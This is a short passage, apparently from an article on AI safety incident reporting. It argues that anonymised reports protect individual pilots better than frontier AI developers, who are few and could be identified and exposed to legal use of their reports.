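Removing names also protects a pilot better than it would protect a large developer. Thousands of pilots could have sent a report about a misheard instruction, but only a few companies train the most advanced models, and a description of an unusual test may identify one of them. Hoefer points out that plaintiffs and prosecutors could then use the report. The developer would therefore need a legal limit on its use, which SAFE can't grant.
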